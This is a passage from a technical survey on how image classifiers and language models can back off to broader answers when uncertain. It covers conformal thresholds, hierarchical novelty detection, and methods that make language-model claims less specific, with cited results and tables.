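3. For a target accuracy of 95% and *n* images, take the threshold at position 0.95 × (*n* + 1), rounded up.

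If the photograph in the dog example shows a Labrador, the classifier is right at any threshold, so the image's value is 0. If it shows a beagle, the classifier is right only if it gives an answer more general than "retriever", so the value is just above 0.84. If it shows a cat, the value is just above 0.92. With 5,000 calibration images, the algorithm uses the 4,751st value.

The method comes from conformal prediction, which uses a calibration set of held-out examples to produce sets of answers that contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Goren and colleagues prove that accuracy on new images will fall within a margin of the target, with a probability the user selects. The margin shrinks as the calibration set grows. For a 95% target and a 90% probability, their formula gives a margin of about 1.6 percentage points with 500 calibration images and about 0.5 points with 5,000.

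The guarantee requires the calibration images and the new ones to be exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same source. A hospital that calibrates a classifier on images from one scanner has no guarantee when it uses the classifier on images from another. The guarantee covers average accuracy over all images, so a classifier could meet a 95% target while getting most images of a rare class wrong. The 95% is also not the probability that any particular answer is right.

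The proof also assumes that every calibration image has a different threshold. In practice, all images that the classifier already identifies correctly share a threshold of 0. If these make up more than the target share, the classifier will overshoot the target. This is why Goren and colleagues' method missed a 70% target by almost 11 percentage points on average. At higher targets, where a classifier has to back off, it was very precise:

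| Target accuracy | Average miss, DARTS | Average miss, Goren and colleagues | Coverage, DARTS | Coverage, Goren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.73 points | 0.02 points | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 95% | 0.69 points | 0.02 points | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.63 points | 0.02 points | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| 99.5% | 0.40 points | 0.02 points | 0.13 | 0.26 |

These are averages over all 1,115 classifiers, with 1,000 random calibration sets for each. The last rows show that the average classifier lost 60% of its coverage when it had to be right 99% of the time.

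### Which training methods helped

Goren and colleagues also compared pairs of classifiers with the same architecture but different training. The table gives the median change from adding each method, relative to the classifier without it.

| Training method | Reduction in area under the curve | Increase in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP (learning from images paired with captions) | 38% | 7.9% |
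| Pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet | 19% | 2.0% |
| Semi-supervised learning (adding images without reliable labels) | 19% | 4.1% |
| Distillation (learning to imitate another network) | 12% | 1.5% |
| Adversarial training (adding images altered to cause errors) | 6% | 0.9% |

They suggest that captions may teach CLIP models concepts that images alone do not, though the models' enormous training sets could also explain the result. Much of CLIP's advantage may come from making fewer mistakes. If a classifier starts at 80% accuracy, a relative increase of 7.9% takes it to about 86%, which removes almost a third of its errors. Accuracy explains less of the benefit from pretraining, which by the same calculation removes only about 8% of errors but reduces the area by 19%.

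The CLIP models in the table have a final layer trained on ImageNet's labels. CLIP models can also classify images without this layer, by comparing each image with the category names. In a separate comparison, models with the layer had an area 45% smaller on average than the same models without it, and a higher AUROC in every case. The hierarchy was the same with and without the layer, so the gain came from better predictions. When Goren and colleagues trained classifiers specifically to back off well, the area fell by only 3% to 5%.

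### What later methods changed

A threshold expresses how bad an error is compared with a loss of detail. *To Each Metric Its Decoding* (Plaud, Perez-Lebel and colleagues, 2025) derives the best rule for a given measure of how bad an answer is. One common measure counts the steps in the tree between the answer and the true class. Moving down one level shortens this distance by one step if the true class lies in that branch and lengthens it by one if it doesn't, so moving down reduces the expected distance only when the branch has a probability above 0.5. If each level of detail also carries a penalty *c*, the threshold rises to (1 + *c*) ÷ 2. The thresholds of 0.80 and 0.90 in the dog example correspond to penalties of 0.6 and 0.8.

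Their rules improved most measures by 1% to 5% over the average of the alternatives. The benefit grew as they blurred the test images, because any sensible rule gives the same answer when a classifier is almost certain. As a photograph of a golden retriever became blurrier, the answer from one of their rules changed from "golden retriever" to "hunting dog", which is still correct. Always choosing the most probable specific class gave wrong answers at the two highest levels of blur.

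Liu and Zhuang (2026), in *H²EDL*, change the classifier itself so that it keeps a separate record of evidence at every branching point in the tree. This lets it tell whether a 50–50 split between two branches comes from conflicting evidence or a lack of evidence. The probabilities are 0.5 whether the model has 49 units of evidence for each branch or none for either, but its measure of missing evidence is 0.02 in the first case and 1 in the second. For a photograph of an aircraft, the model might find strong evidence for the manufacturer, less for the family and very little for the exact variant. Liu and Zhuang caution that this profile describes where the evidence runs out and is not a calibrated estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

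Simple thresholds are still used in practice. *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.6, and at least 92.5% of predictions met it without falling back to a coarser level. At one of the broad levels, almost 6% of predictions fell below the threshold and would have had no valid answer without the fallback.

### Does the hierarchy create a better signal of ignorance?

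Back-off combines the probabilities the classifier already had with information about how the categories relate, so it can distinguish doubt about the breed from doubt about the species without any new information about the photograph. Suppose the probabilities of golden retriever and cat in the dog example were swapped, giving Labrador 0.46, cat 0.38, golden retriever 0.08 and beagle 0.08. Any confidence score that ignores the tree would stay the same, because the four numbers are the same. But "dog" now totals only 0.62, so at a threshold of 0.80 the answer changes from "retriever" to "mammal".

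Building the tree into training could improve the probabilities, but the evidence is mixed. Valmadre compared several methods on photographs of 10,000 species. A flat classifier, trained without the tree, beat the top-down classifiers at every balance between accuracy and detail. When 95% of answers had to be correct, the flat classifier retained 46% of the available information, compared with 36% for a standard top-down classifier.

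One likely reason is that broad categories are too varied to learn directly. Valmadre trained flat classifiers on labels at different levels of the tree and tested them all at the same broad level. The classifier trained only on the broad labels was 82.7% accurate, while the one trained on individual species, which added up their probabilities, was 87.3% accurate.

Two other methods that used the tree in training did better than the flat classifier, retaining 51% and 49% of the information at the same accuracy. The first penalises confusion with a wrong category more heavily than a correct but vague answer. It also beat the flat classifier on ImageNet, where the second did worse than the flat classifier. Training with a hierarchy can therefore produce a better signal, but the gains are modest and depend on the method.

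Liu and Zhuang report similar results. On photographs of skin lesions, their model had an expected calibration error of 16%, compared with 31% for a flat classifier. A classifier with the same tree and ordinary probabilities scored 32%, so the improvement came from how the model handles evidence, not from the tree alone. They claim no improvement in selective prediction, because their method improves calibration without changing which images rank as most certain.

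A hierarchy mainly helps by making better use of an existing confidence score. It lets the classifier give a useful, more general answer in some cases where it would otherwise abstain, and it shows which detail is in doubt. How well the score detects mistakes still depends mostly on what the classifier has learned.

### Confident errors in distant branches

Back-off works best when the wrong answer is close to the right one in the hierarchy. If a classifier mistakes a golden retriever for a Labrador, moving up one level corrects the error. If it assigns a 97% probability to "cat" for a photograph of a beagle, it will answer "cat" at any threshold up to 97%. Above that, it can only back off to "mammal", because no narrower category in the hierarchy contains both animals.

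Distant errors can be common. When Liu and Zhuang's flat classifier misidentified an aircraft, it got the manufacturer right only 39% of the time. Their own model raised this to 46%, with similar overall accuracy, so naming only the manufacturer would still be wrong for more than half of its errors. On the skin lesions, 70% to 74% of all errors came from a single choice among four broad branches. Such errors also tend to be the most serious, since calling a melanoma benign could be fatal, while confusing two types of mole may matter little.

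Goren and colleagues' results suggest that back-off mainly fixes errors between similar categories. When they repeated their comparison with a measure that gives more weight to errors between distant categories, Climbing's advantage over Selective fell from 15% to 5%.

### Trees that do not match appearance

An image classifier confuses things that look alike, but these can be far apart in a taxonomy, which groups things by meaning or ancestry. *Conformal Prediction in Hierarchical Classification with Constrained Representation Complexity* (Mortier, Javanmardi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a photograph of bird's-foot trefoil, from a collection covering 1,000 plant species. The classifier could not distinguish it from the wild tulip and the lesser celandine. All three have yellow flowers but belong to different families. When the answer had to be a single category, the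 classifier fell back on the root, which covers all 1,000 species. When it could combine up to three categories, it returned just those three plants.

Designers can therefore limit how many categories an answer may combine. A limit of one gives ordinary back-off. With no limit, the tree has no effect and an answer can be any list of classes, which may be long and hard to interpret. Mortier and colleagues' method works with any limit in between and still guarantees that answers include the correct class at the chosen rate. In the swapped version of the dog example, a limit of two would allow the answer "Labrador or cat", which has a probability of 0.84, instead of "mammal".

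Some categories also have more than one parent. A guide dog, for example, is both a dog and a working animal. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (2025) extends the approach to taxonomies that allow this. Its method searches for a combination of categories that meets the guarantee and is both short and specific.

Designers can also use visual similarity directly. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) describes a system that classifies defects on the silicon wafers used to make computer chips. When the system is unsure between two defects with similar shapes, its uncertainty can help an engineer with the diagnosis. Uncertainty spread over unrelated defects is less informative. The system therefore has an option between classifying a wafer automatically and sending it for full review.

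## What happens when an input fits no known category?

Back-off among known classes assumes the true class is one the classifier has learned. Suppose the classifier trained only on Labradors, golden retrievers, beagles and cats receives a photograph of a dachshund or a bicycle. Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution because they fall outside the range of the training data. The four probabilities must still add up to 1, so the classifier divides all the probability among four wrong answers.

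It may even give one of them a high probability. A neural network computes a raw score for each class, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

Probability of a class = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all known classes

The conversion from scores to probabilities depends only on the differences between scores. If cat scores 5 and each dog breed scores 1, "cat" has a probability of 95%. If cat scores −5 and each breed scores −9, the probability is the same. The low scores may mean that the image resembles none of the classes, but the conversion discards that information.

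Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, measured the effect in an object detector, a system that locates and names the objects in a photograph. Their detector had learned 20 classes and had no output for anything else, so it gave a known label to every unfamiliar object it located. It labelled trucks as cars 66% of the time. Adding a "not known" output fixed the labels, but empty background scored even higher as "not known" than the unfamiliar objects did. The background crowded them out, and the detector reported fewer than 1% of them. Ranking the candidate boxes by how well each fitted an object raised this to 43.5%.

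Adding probabilities up the tree can prevent some errors. If the dachshund gets 0.50 for beagle, 0.45 for the two retrievers and 0.05 for cat, "dog" totals 0.95 and is correct. But a blurry beagle could produce the same numbers, so the user can't tell whether to take a better photograph or conclude that the breed is new to the system. The result is worse for the bicycle, because the classifier gives every input a probability of 1 of being a mammal. The classifier can answer "dog of unknown breed" only if that is one of its options.

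### An "unknown" option at every level

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, added such options to the taxonomy. Their tree contains the known specific classes and the broader classes above them, called super classes. For each super class s, they define N(s) as the set of all novel classes whose closest known class is s. In the small tree, dachshunds and poodles belong to N(dog), and horses belong to N(mammal). The system has no examples that would distinguish the members of N(s), so it treats the whole set as one extra class:

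P(s) = sum of P(each known child of s) + P(N(s))

The probability of "dog" is now the sum for retriever, beagle and unknown dog. Ordinary back-off in effect sets the last term to zero.

Lee and colleagues' top-down method gives each super class its own classifier, which divides probability among that class's children. It works as follows:

1. Start at the root and compute the probabilities of its children.
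2. Measure how far these are from an even split. With two children, a 50–50 split scores 0 and a 90–10 split scores 0.51.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, move to the most probable child and repeat until reaching a known specific class. Otherwise, stop and report an unknown member of the current class.

The classifiers learn to produce even splits for unfamiliar inputs. The classifier for "dog", for example, also trains on photographs of cats, with an even split among the kinds of dog as its target. The method's weakness is that errors accumulate. If each of four decisions is right 90% of the time, all four are right only 66% of the time.

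The flattened method makes a single decision, picking the most probable option from a list of every known specific class and every "unknown" option, which gives seven choices in the small tree. Nobody has training images for the "unknown" options. One solution is to relabel a random share of the known images, so that some Labradors become "unknown retriever", but this penalises the network for recognising those Labradors. Leave-one-out training instead hides part of the tree temporarily. A photograph of a Labrador then serves as an example of an unknown retriever when "Labrador" is hidden, or of an unknown dog when all retrievers are hidden.

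Lee and colleagues tested these methods on ImageNet, with 1,000 known classes and about 16,000 novel ones, and on smaller collections of animal and bird images. They adjusted each method until it identified 50% of the known images correctly, then counted how often it assigned a novel image to exactly the right super class.

| Method | ImageNet | Animals | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARTS, adapted to novel classes | 10.9% | 36.8% | 40.4% |
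| Relabelling | 15.3% | 45.7% | 38.2% |
| Leave-one-out | 15.7% | 50.0% | 40.8% |
| Top-down outputs fed into leave-one-out | 18.8% | 53.6% | 43.3% |

The ImageNet tree had 396 super classes, so 18.8% is far above chance, and near misses, such as "animal" for an unknown dog, count as wrong. The rate is still low for a system that also gets half the known images wrong. Any of these methods can detect more novel objects by favouring the "unknown" options, but it will then label more known objects as unknown.

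### Stopping where the input becomes unfamiliar

Linderman, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grain Inference on Out-of-Distribution Data with Hierarchical Classification*, did without explicit "unknown" classes. Their hierarchical softmax multiplies probabilities down the path to a specific class. They then score novelty by the path's total probability, or by its average entropy, which measures how evenly each decision was split. With imaginary figures for two photographs that the classifier labels "beagle":

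| | Dachshund (unknown) | Beagle (known) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of dog, if a mammal | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Probability of beagle, if a dog | 0.55 | 0.97 |
| Probability of the whole path | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Average entropy | 0.59 bits | 0.14 bits |

The designer chooses what share of images from known categories must pass, such as 95%, and uses held-out examples to set thresholds that achieve this. The system finds the most probable specific class, then moves down the hierarchy from the root towards it. When a step fails its threshold, the system returns the category above. With a threshold of 0.80, the dachshund passes at "dog" and fails at "beagle", so the system returns "dog".

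On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this procedure placed 73% of novel images at the right node and identified 74% of known ones. When it always named a specific class, it identified about 83% of known images. However, 15 of the 17 novel classes came from broad branches that differed greatly from the training classes. On the full ImageNet, the best flat method separated known images from novel ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.79 against 0.78 for the hierarchy with a comparable score. When Linderman and colleagues' system misplaced a novel image, it usually gave too specific an answer, mistaking the new class for a related known one.

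### How far to back off

Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025), in *ProHOC*, found this tendency to be severe. They reran Linderman and colleagues' method on three image collections with thresholds tuned on the test images, which should have improved its results. The method still placed only 8% to 14% of novel images correctly.

ProHOC trains a separate network for each level of the tree. To score whether a dog is of an unknown kind, it uses the network for the level below, adding the probability given to non-dog classes to the entropy among the dog classes. Suppose that network assigns 0.40 to retriever, 0.35 to beagle and 0.25 to cat. The non-dog probability is 0.25 and the entropy, using natural logarithms, is 0.69, so the score is 0.94. Dividing this by the sum of the score and the two dog probabilities, 1.69, gives "unknown dog" a probability of 56%. If the network had assigned 0.96 to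 retriever and 0.02 to each of the others, "unknown dog" would get 11%.

| Collection | Linderman and colleagues: known / novel | ProHOC: known / novel |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, simplified tree | 76.8% / 7.8% | 62.5% / 30.3% |
| Plant and animal species | 68.1% / 8.4% | 57.7% / 35.6% |
| Aircraft | 77.9% / 14.4% | 78.0% / 22.7% |

ProHOC's gains came with lower accuracy on known classes, except on aircraft. Part of its advantage came from training on broad labels. At the correct level of the tree, its networks classified 67% of novel aircraft correctly, compared with 50% when adding up the probabilities from the most specific network. Valmadre found the reverse for broad categories of species, so a network that is better at familiar classes may not be better at unfamiliar ones.

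The ranking changed again when Zhang and colleagues ran five methods on the same detected objects, with 60 known classes and 20 unknown. Every unknown object belonged to a group such as "vehicle" or "furniture". Their method, which models each group as a region around its known members and learns how much room to leave for new ones, chose the right group 49.5% of the time. Linderman and colleagues' method scored 45.4%, DARTS 38.2% and Lee and colleagues' 33.1%. ProHOC scored 17.8% because it usually answered "object", which was always too general in this test. A method's success depends heavily on whether its answers are at the right level of generality for the new inputs, and developers rarely know that level in advance.

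Confidence in an "unknown" answer is also hard to interpret. *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification* (Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand, 2026) examined ProHOC's answers on photographs of species. Higher confidence meant higher accuracy when ProHOC named a known species, but confidence was unrelated to accuracy when it answered with a broader category, which stands for an unknown member of that category. The total probability of everything in the category, known or unknown, did track accuracy. The system could therefore judge whether an animal was some kind of dog much better than whether it was a new kind.

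### Near and far novelty

For a dog-breed classifier that wasn't trained on dachshunds, a dachshund is near novelty and a bicycle is far novelty. Near novelty is usually harder to detect because the new class shares most of its features with known ones. In Linderman and colleagues' 100-class test, their best version reached an AUROC of 0.97 for new classes from distant branches but only 0.79 for those closely related to known classes.

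*ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) compared 22 methods for detecting novel images, using photographs of objects taken by an industrial sorting machine. The known classes were foods such as almonds or varieties of wheat. Novel images were near (other foods), far (objects such as stones and glass) or extreme (unrelated photographs). The table gives the share of novel images that three methods accepted as known when set to accept 95% of known images.

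| Method | Near | Far | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns in the network's intermediate layers (GRAM) | 36% | 20% | 0% |
| Distance to the nearest training images | 44% | 34% | 19% |
| Highest class probability | 69% | 61% | 57% |

Ordinary class probabilities barely got better at detecting unknown inputs as those inputs became stranger. GRAM did much better, though the unrelated photographs also lacked the machine's plain blue background, which may have made them easy to reject. Even GRAM made errors that no person would. With almonds as the known classes, one network accepted 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts. Krumpl and colleagues argue that a factory can't afford to throw away 5% of good food. When GRAM had to keep 99% of the good food, it also accepted 37% of far-novelty inputs.

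Some tests of far novelty are not clear-cut. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined four collections that researchers commonly use as far novelty for ImageNet, and reports that 94% to 99% of their images passed a visual similarity test that 95% of ImageNet's own held-out images passed. One photograph appeared in both ImageNet and a supposedly novel collection.

### Vision-language models

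Models that learn from images and text can recognise far more categories than a classifier with a fixed list, but developers can still give them a list of known classes. *NegRefine* (2025) describes the usual approach with CLIP, which is to reject an image that matches none of the listed names well enough. Larger models can also answer in words, so a user can ask for as much detail as the image supports.

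*TerraIncognita* (Chiranjeevi, Zaremehrjerdi et al., 2025) tested 12 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3 Opus, on photographs of 100 well-documented insect species and 100 rare or possibly undescribed ones. Each model had to give the order, family, genus and species, answering "Unknown" wherever it was uncertain. Claude 3 Opus correctly withheld an identification for 88% of the rare insects, but it never named a species for the well-documented ones either. GPT-4.1 named a species for 61% of the well-documented insects and correctly withheld one for 55% of the rare ones. It identified the order perfectly, but its species names had an F1 score of zero, so the best answer it could support for either kind of insect was a broad one.

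Later results show the same decline in accuracy from general to specific categories. The 18 models in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (2026) averaged 73% accuracy at phylum level, 38% at family level and 12% at species level on the same images. The phylum figure overstates their ability because half the images showed chordates, the phylum that includes all vertebrates. Distance from familiar categories doesn't fully explain where such models fail. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) found that they recognised one set of unusual concepts less often than another, although both were about equally far from ImageNet's categories.

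### The limits of a fixed taxonomy

A partial answer is only as specific as the known classes allow. In one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the system knew only one branch of the "kitchen" group, so it could not learn what kitchen objects have in common, and the best available answer for a fork was "object". "Object" was also the best available answer for 90% to 97% of the unknown objects in the first three stages of a standard benchmark. The "unknown" option also groups new classes together, so "unknown dog" does not show whether two photographs are of the same new breed.

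Hierarchies that don't reflect visual similarity cause problems here too. Wallin and colleagues note that their method can't be expected to place a new class correctly if it shares no visible features with its siblings. They therefore rearranged part of ImageNet's hierarchy, which had put laptops nine steps away from computer keyboards.

A system can also compare each input with stored examples. *DeepTaxon* (2026) describes a system that retrieves labelled photographs of similar species, then either names the species or flags a probable new one. "New" here means absent from the stored collection, which may omit species that biologists described long ago.

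### Differences that the features do not record

Every method so far works from features, the numbers a network converts an image into. If two images produce identical features, any score computed from those features is identical too, so no threshold can accept one image and reject the other. For example, if a network has learned to discard colour, these methods cannot detect an input that is new only in its colour.

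In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove a version of this for networks that learn without labels. These networks train on a substitute task, such as recognising that two altered copies came from the same photograph. In the proof, the network keeps only the information that this task requires. If that information is statistically independent of the distinction between classes, the network's features contain nothing about it, and detection must fail. The paper calls this label blindness.

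To test for it, Yang and colleagues held out a random quarter of the classes in a collection and treated them as novel. In the facial expression test, the same face could appear with both a known and a novel expression. Methods that learned without labels had AUROCs of 0.46 to 0.55, close to chance, while a basic classifier trained with labels reached 0.71. A method based on CLIP scored between 0.44 and 0.59 on expressions but between 0.65 and 0.81 on car models. The researchers attribute the difference to CLIP's training captions, which often named a car's make and model but used words like "angry" for pictures without faces, such as a clenched fist.

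Better features can't help if the image lacks the necessary evidence. Some bird species look almost identical and differ mainly in their songs. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) collected photographs that experienced birdwatchers could identify only to genus, because they needed to hear the bird or the view was poor. The confidence of the tested models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, distinguished these photographs from identifiable ones at close to chance. Yet those two models named the right genus for about 60% of the birds that couldn't be identified to species, so they could often have given a correct partial answer.

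## Can language models answer only as precisely as they know?

An image classifier can find a broader answer by moving up a tree of categories that its designers supply. A language model writes free text without such a tree, so it needs another way to find a broader answer that it can support. *Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) measures how general a phrase is without a fixed hierarchy. It represents concepts as points in a space, with general ones near the centre and specific ones further out, and converts their positions into a generality score. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29, and "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

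Across four sets of questions and six language models, wrong answers were the most specific on average, scoring 66.0 compared with 69.6 for right answers, where a lower score means a more specific answer. Part of the difference arises because the questions the models got wrong had more specific correct answers. The models' wording often gives no warning either, as 75% of wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) contained no hedge.

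### Finding what several answers share

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the professor Mark Bils was born. Its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Bils was born on 1 December 1958, so all three dates are wrong, but they have the right year. A standard test would mark all three wrong, and would also reject "1958" if its answer key contained only the full date.

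They therefore proposed GRANOLA QA (short for "granularity of labels"), a way of testing question answering in which each question has a list of correct answers from specific to general. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the list is Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex, England. Two measures describe a model's performance:

- Accuracy = answers that match any entry on the list ÷ answers given
- Informativeness of a correct answer = e^(−λ(*i* − 1)), where *i* is the position of the most specific entry it matches

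Wrong answers and abstentions have an informativeness of 0. The evaluator chooses λ, which sets how quickly credit falls as answers become more general. If λ is 0.5, "Westcliff-on-Sea" earns 1, "Essex" 0.61 and "England" 0.37.

Yona and colleagues built a test of this kind from about 12,000 questions that already had one correct answer. They had a language model write broader answers using descriptions from Wikidata. They checked the answers to 124 questions by hand and found no factual errors. About 6% had a different fault, such as answering "a music label" when the question asked which music label represents a singer.

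They also introduced a method called decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), which has two steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, with some randomness in its output.
2. Ask a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all the responses, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common.

For Bils, this gives "1958". Counting the broader answers as correct raised DRAG's accuracy by nearly 20 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for ordinary decoding. These gains show how much correct information a standard answer key misses. Error rates are a better measure of DRAG's lead over ordinary decoding. Google's medium-sized PaLM 2 got 50% of the questions wrong with ordinary decoding and 35% to 37% wrong with DRAG. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced errors by a similar amount, but it then abstained on about 20% of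 questions. DRAG abstained on only 7%, and about 20% of its answers were correct but general.

With DRAG, accuracy on the most specific answers fell steeply for obscure people and places, but accuracy counting correct answers at any level of detail eventually stopped falling. Language models may therefore know general facts about a subject without knowing the details. Some of this accuracy could also come from guessing. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as the birthplace of anyone with a Russian-sounding name, but it would rarely guess the right city.

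### Vaguer claims with a guaranteed error rate

DRAG offers no control over how often its answers are right. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add this control by treating every claim as a set of possibilities. "Born in 1958" leaves 365 days open. Abstaining leaves every possibility open, which makes it the vaguest response of all. Their method builds a series of increasingly broad claims and uses questions with known answers to decide how far along the series to go:

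1. Sample 100 answers from the model and group those with the same meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer, then add the answers closest to it in meaning to form larger and larger sets.
3. Have a language model write a claim that covers each set and excludes the remaining answers.
4. Use the questions with known answers to choose how many of the 100 samples a claim must cover.

Suppose a model is asked when Brexit happened and its most common answer is 2020. The method adds 2019 before it adds 2016, even if the model answers 2016 more often than 2019, because a natural claim can more easily cover neighbouring years. When the model was asked where Pepi Litman was born, its most common answer was Kiev. The method broadened this to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then dropped "central or eastern".

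The last step resembles the conformal method for image classifiers, but here a broader claim isn't guaranteed to be right whenever a narrower one is. A language model writes the claims, and its "broader" claim may exclude the original answer. Jiang and colleagues therefore use a procedure called Learn-Then-Test, which tests whether the error rate might exceed the chosen limit at each possible setting and accepts only the settings that pass.

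They tested this with Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its designers chose to be difficult for GPT-4. Accuracy on new questions stayed within the guaranteed range. But the error limits ran from 95% down to 55%, so even the strictest limit guaranteed only 45% accuracy. This is higher than the 38% that the much stronger GPT-4o scored on SimpleQA, but GPT-4o had to give specific answers, while the rewritten claims could be less specific. The guarantee also held on Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches on which the model was more accurate to begin with.

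Simply asking Llama to make its claims less specific worked poorly. It tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and the amount of detail it removed did not match the level of confidence requested.

### Editing a long answer claim by claim

A biography contains dozens of facts, and a model may be sure of only some of them. In February 2023, Google's Bard chatbot wrote in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside the solar system. Other telescopes had done so almost two decades earlier, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value as the mistake drew attention. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, note that the claim would have been correct without the words "very first".

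Their method, Selective Abstraction, looks for such changes automatically. Take the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897":

1. **Splitting.** The model divides its text into separate claims, such as Earhart's nationality, profession and date of birth.
2. **Scoring.** It states how confident it is in each claim.
3. **Abstracting.** For each claim below a chosen threshold, it writes a series of less specific versions, such as "born in July 1897" and "born in 1897", and gives each a confidence score. The method keeps the most specific version that passes the threshold and removes the claim if none does.
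4. **Rebuilding.** The model combines the selected claims into fluent text.

To measure risk, Goren and colleagues had another AI system search Wikipedia for evidence and counted the share of claims it could not support. To measure coverage, they adapted their formula for image classifiers, counting entities such as people instead of specific classes:

Information in a claim = 1 − log(entities that fit the claim) ÷ log(all entities of that type)

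Wikidata lists about 12.4 million people, including 20,313 born in London and 135,340 born in England. "Born in London" therefore has an information value of 0.39, and "born in England" has a value of 0.28. Coverage is the total information in the edited text divided by the total in the original.

They tested five models on 183 requests for biographies and 76 questions on other subjects. The table shows how much Selective Abstraction reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve compared with two alternatives. One removes uncertain claims, and the other lets the model rewrite each one freely, without a series of versions to choose from.

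| Model | Biographies: against removal | Biographies: against rewriting | Other subjects: against removal | Other subjects: against rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 17.3% | 10.7% | 13.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | −0.4% | 20.4% | 7.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 12.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 14.2% | 3.1% | 11.3% | 3.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.5% | 4.3% | 9.9% | 5.1% |

Selective Abstraction beat removal for every model. Its advantage over free rewriting was smaller, and disappeared for gpt-oss-120b on biographies. Much of the benefit therefore comes from making claims less specific, whatever the method. At the same coverage, a version of DRAG for long texts had a higher risk than Selective Abstraction, by an average of 16 percentage points on biographies and 26 points on other subjects.

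The method can't make up for a model's limited knowledge of the subject. The area for gpt-oss-20b on biographies was still 0.59 after editing, so on average more than half of its claims lacked support. The method also leaves an incorrect claim unchanged if the model's confidence in it is high. Goren and colleagues tried confidence scores based on the model's internal probabilities, but they got the best results from the confidence that models stated in words.

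### Checking claims against evidence

Agents often retrieve documents before they answer, so they can compare each claim with what they found. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes this comparison after an agent drafts its answer. The system can keep a claim, replace it with one broader version, or omit it. If the documents show that two parties signed an agreement in Geneva but don't give the year, the system can remove the year and keep the city.

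A supported claim scores 1 as written and 0.6 in a broader form. An omitted claim scores 0, and an unsupported one scores −1. Suppose a claim has a 70% chance of being supported as written and a 95% chance in its broader form. The original has an expected score of 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40, and the broader version has 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.52, so backing off to the broader version is better. If the broader version had only a 60% chance of being supported, its expected score would be negative, and omitting the claim would be better than broadening it.

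The system doesn't have these exact probabilities, so it estimates how well the evidence supports each version. It then uses held-out examples to choose two thresholds, one for original claims and one for broader ones. It considers only thresholds for which a statistical test on those examples indicates that at most 10% of the claims it outputs are unsupported. Huang and colleagues tested it on drafts that GPT-5.4 wrote for 2,280 prompts.

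| Method | Claims in the output | Supported | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 11,705 | 92.3% | 0.846 |
| Withhold whole answers | 7,365 | 98.3% | 0.607 |
| Delete weak claims | 10,823 | 98.8% | 0.902 |
| Back off, with preset thresholds | 10,948 | 99.3% | 0.852 |
| Back off, with calibrated thresholds | 11,085 | 98.7% | 0.913 |
| Back off, with perfect knowledge of support | 11,056 | 100% | 0.936 |

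The calibrated system scored only 0.011 higher than deletion. The evidence already supported 92% of the original claims, so there was little to repair. The choice of thresholds mattered more, because the preset ones made the system replace or omit many claims that the evidence supported. When such a system weakens or omits a claim, an agent could respond by searching again or asking for human review.

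### Training a model to choose the level of detail

All these methods require extra work each time a model answers. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) instead trained models to answer at the right level of detail straight away. Earlier, *InFact* (2025) had used the answer lists from GRANOLA QA to train models to give more informative correct answers. Ellinger and Groh wanted models to express what they already knew, so they built most of their training examples from each model's own responses.

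They chose 1,640 prominent people from a Wikipedia list and collected the dates and places of their births and deaths. For each fact, they created a training example as follows:

1. Ask the model the question 20 times.
2. Find the most specific value that at least 16 of the 20 responses support.
3. Rewrite the model's own responses so that they give this value and nothing more specific.
4. If the responses are usable but no value has enough support, use "I don't know" as the target.

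If 20 responses gave different birthdays in 1879, the target would be "1879". The targets depend only on agreement among the responses, and nobody checks whether they are true. They also differ between models. LFM2.5, the smallest of the four models, had 89 targets that were exact days and 748 that were "I don't know", while Gemma 4, the largest, had 1,318 and 105.

Ellinger and Groh added a few examples on other topics, such as who founded a company, to help the models generalise. For these examples, they gave the model a correct answer and 20 wrong ones of the same kind and level of detail, and checked whether it assigned the correct answer the highest probability. They used the most specific answer that passed, if every broader answer passed too.

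#### A measure that rewards detail and penalises errors

To judge the results, they defined the utility of an answer:

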